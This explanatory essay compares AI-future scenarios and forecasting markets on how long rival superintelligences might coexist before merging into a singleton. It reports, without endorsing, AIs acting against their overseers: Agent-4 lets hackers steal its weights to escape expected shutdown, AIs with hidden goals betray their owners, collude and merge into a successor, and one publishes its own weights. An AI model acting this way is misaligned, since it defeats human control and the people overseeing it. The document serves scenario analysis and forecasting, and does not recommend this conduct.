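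The AIs combine even faster, within about a month of Agent-4's creation. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, hoping to find an ally. DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, agrees to cooperate. To stop either from cheating, they form what AI Futures Project compares to a corporate merger, in which hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems depend on one another throughout the Chinese project.

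Agent-4 then publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries. As a result, many more countries could have very powerful AI. But every copy has the same goals, so the world could look more multipolar while having fewer independent powers.

The scenario again leads to a Consensus-1. A LessWrong reader discussing *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes it as a superintelligence that rules the Earth and enforces a treaty. The treaty limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources of space and DeepCent's AI to 50%, and leaves the rest for people to distribute. The former rivals keep their property, but they can no longer fight over it, so the world is a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Another reader, on the AI Futures Project blog, doubts that people would still be in charge once such an enforcer existed.

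### A balance that lasts until 2040

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, rivals coexist for much longer because the United States and China deliberately delay superintelligence by ten years. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal in July, and the EA Forum's thread on *AI 2040* lists six authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

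Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the balance works. Its author helped write *AI 2027* and contributed some of the new scenario, but speaks only for himself. In the late 2020s the two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips. They also trace existing chips, and the team estimates they could find 98.5% of them. All of these go to data centres that both sides can inspect. The countries then raise the permitted level of AI together, pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts, and spend several years using those systems to solve alignment.

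Economic growth could upset the balance even if neither country cheated. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor. Growth under the slowdown would still be very fast by past standards. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is between seven and eight doublings, slightly more than Hanson counted for the whole farming era. The podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

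In the scenario, superintelligence arrives a little over ten years after the agreement. Astral Codex Ten also argues that the agreement could not last much longer than that, and concludes that the two countries should achieve what they want from it "within a decade or two". Among recent scenarios, this comes closest to a stated estimate of how long two AI powers could keep each other from gaining a lead.

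The first reason is that treaties fail. START and New START, the American and Russian treaties limiting long-range nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, until New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. One arrangement lasted more than ten times as long as the other, so the estimate is uncertain.

Secret projects set a second limit. The team calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive strategic advantage. According to a reply in the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, inspectors might discover such a project, monitoring would make it hard to use the best legal AIs for forbidden research, and the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the agreement. The decade estimate depends heavily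 on how many chips the inspectors find, and nobody has yet tried to find them all.

The last main limit is technical progress, because better chips and methods would eventually let people train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide anywhere. Inspecting large data centres would then no longer be enough. Astral Codex Ten expects this problem to become pressing within a few decades.

Around 2040 the countries give trustworthy AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Whether this ends the multipolar world depends on whom the AIs serve. Astral Codex Ten expects countries or companies to give their AIs different values, and the AIs to settle conflicts by bargaining. The AIs form a singleton if they bind themselves to a common authority. But if each can still refuse, several powers remain, and only the agreement's most dangerous phase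 ends in 2040.

### Stories that stop too early

*The future of AI*, published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers a more varied set of five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought and gives them no probabilities. Five of the ten endings have dates that help show how long powerful rivals might coexist.

| Ending | Rivals coexist from | Last relevant date | Situation at that date | Implied duration |
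|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot war | June 2027 | August 2028 | War between the United States and China | At least 14 months |
| Multipolar world | June 2027 | Late 2029 | Three rival blocs | At least about 2½ years |
| Unstable pause | Early 2029 or before | Mid-2031 | A weakening agreement | At least about 2½ years |
| The cognitive revolution | January 2029 | Late 2032 | A world government beginning to form | At least almost 4 years |
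| Loss of control | January 2029 | First half of 2032 | The AIs create a single successor | A little over 3 years |

The rivalry clearly ends only in the last of these. In the other four, the last date is where the authors stopped writing, so the duration is a minimum. Averaging the five figures would therefore give too short an answer.

In "Multipolar world", China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear war unless the United States halts its secret AI projects. Both countries agree to pause some military work. Neither can prove that the other is complying or will start a war over unconfirmed evidence, so each crisis passes. European inspectors monitor the truce and argue that they can't police technology they don't have, so Europe develops advanced AI too and becomes a third power.

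The blocs hope to avoid war for two more years, until they can install chips that record all training. If they succeeded, the coexistence would have lasted about four and a half years, and its prospects would be better than when it began. But each crisis gives the inspectors more authority. If this continued until no bloc could defy them, the inspectors would become a singleton that no one had planned.

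The ending in which the rivalry stops closely resembles *AI 2027*. An American company releases its superhuman system, Pantheon, in November 2028, and a Chinese company responds with Sage two months later. Other companies follow by the end of 2029. Most of these systems have hidden goals, which often conflict. They negotiate for months because they fear mutual destruction, then agree to build a successor, Descendent, whose goals are a weighted compromise among theirs. They need only six weeks to work out how to make it faithful to that compromise.

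Descendent only weakly confirms Consensus-1, because the two stories are not independent. CFG gathered informal feedback from the *AI 2027* project while writing its scenarios, and thanks both Kokotajlo and Lifland. The idea of a merger may have persuaded people who were already in contact, rather than occurring to two groups separately.

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future*, published on the blog No Set Gauge, covers a longer period. Its three parts cover 2025 to 2027, 2027 to 2030 and 2030 to 2040, and the author made the story "deliberately extremely specific". According to an Astral Codex Ten note reproduced on the page *L Rudolf L*, the takeoff is extremely slow and the story assumes that people will solve alignment. A slow takeoff gives rivals more time to catch up, and obedient AIs would not make secret deals, so both features favour longer coexistence. But the series ends in 2040,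 so it can show at most 15 years of coexistence, and any powers still separate then could coexist for longer.

### Who does the bargaining

These stories differ most in who negotiates. AIs that have their own goals and can speak for themselves reach an agreement within weeks or months. In every merger described above, at least one of the AIs has betrayed its owners. When governments negotiate, they remain suspicious for years and settle for truces, inspections and pauses.

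It is reasonable to expect AIs to bargain faster than people, because they may think hundreds of times faster, have no voters to satisfy, and might be able to inspect each other's designs. But a writer can easily make a superintelligence succeed where diplomats fail, because nobody can check how it would do so. *AI 2027* compares predicting what a superintelligence would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Its dates for the talks between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 are therefore less reliable than its dates for building chips or training models.

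Loyal AIs might also help to unite the world. In CFG's "The cognitive revolution", most AI systems still act in line with human welfare in 2031, yet by 2032 their coordination across countries is creating something close to a world government. Solving alignment would not guarantee a long multipolar period, because owners could still accept a merger that their loyal AIs recommend.

Scenario writers also have reasons unrelated to evidence to keep the rivalry short. A story about a 60-year standoff would need a new American president every few years, and details invented for its last decades would be almost worthless. Stories that reach an ending will therefore tend to end early. This bias probably affects *AI 2027* less than most, since its authors also tried to model how quickly AI would improve, but they had no comparable model of how long two superintelligences would remain separate.

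### What forecasters have bet on

A prediction market could in principle correct for this, because traders gain nothing from telling a good story. The closest match is *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, taken from a list by the social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis. Traders bet on whether a single superintelligence will exist for long enough to become "more powerful than any single government".

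An undated copy of the market shows a 64% chance, apparently from 18 traders, with a closing date that seems to be 2300. Its comments date from early 2023, less than 20 weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the price is not current. Even a current price would be weak evidence with so few traders.

Anthis explained in the comments that the answer is yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any government before anyone creates a second, and no if the second comes first. The "sufficiently long period" in the question is how long the first superintelligence is the only one, not how long several coexist.

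The answer gives little information about how long a multipolar world would last, as two invented cases show. In one, the first superintelligence appears in January and surpasses every government in March. A second appears in April, and the answer is yes even though the two coexist for a century. In the other case, the second superintelligence appears in February and the first destroys it in March. The answer is no, even though they coexist for only a month.

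An AI more powerful than any one government could still be weaker than several together, so a yes would not establish a singleton in Bostrom's sense. One commenter said that AIs might be superhuman in different fields, making it unclear how many superintelligences there were. Anthis replied that he counted only systems with general intelligence, but traders would still have to judge whether a system was general enough.

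Expert polls have also focused on other questions. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, mainly about when machines would surpass people at various tasks and how good or bad the consequences would be. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2040 could hold any view about how long several such systems would coexist.

Forecasters ask for probabilities partly because an outcome is easier to settle than a length of time. A market on duration would need a clear start and end. It would stay open forever if the rivalry never ended, and it would have to cancel every bet if no rivals appeared. Traders have little reason to tie up their money for decades, and those who expect the rivalry to end in human extinction could never collect their winnings.

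A series of yes-or-no questions would avoid some of these problems. Traders could bet on whether at least two independent superintelligences would still exist one year, five years and 50 years after the second one appeared. If they gave these outcomes chances of 70%, 50% and 40%, the median would be five years, but that figure alone would not show the 40% chance of more than 50. The one-year question could be settled within a year of the second one's appearance, and its result would show how far to trust the other forecasts.
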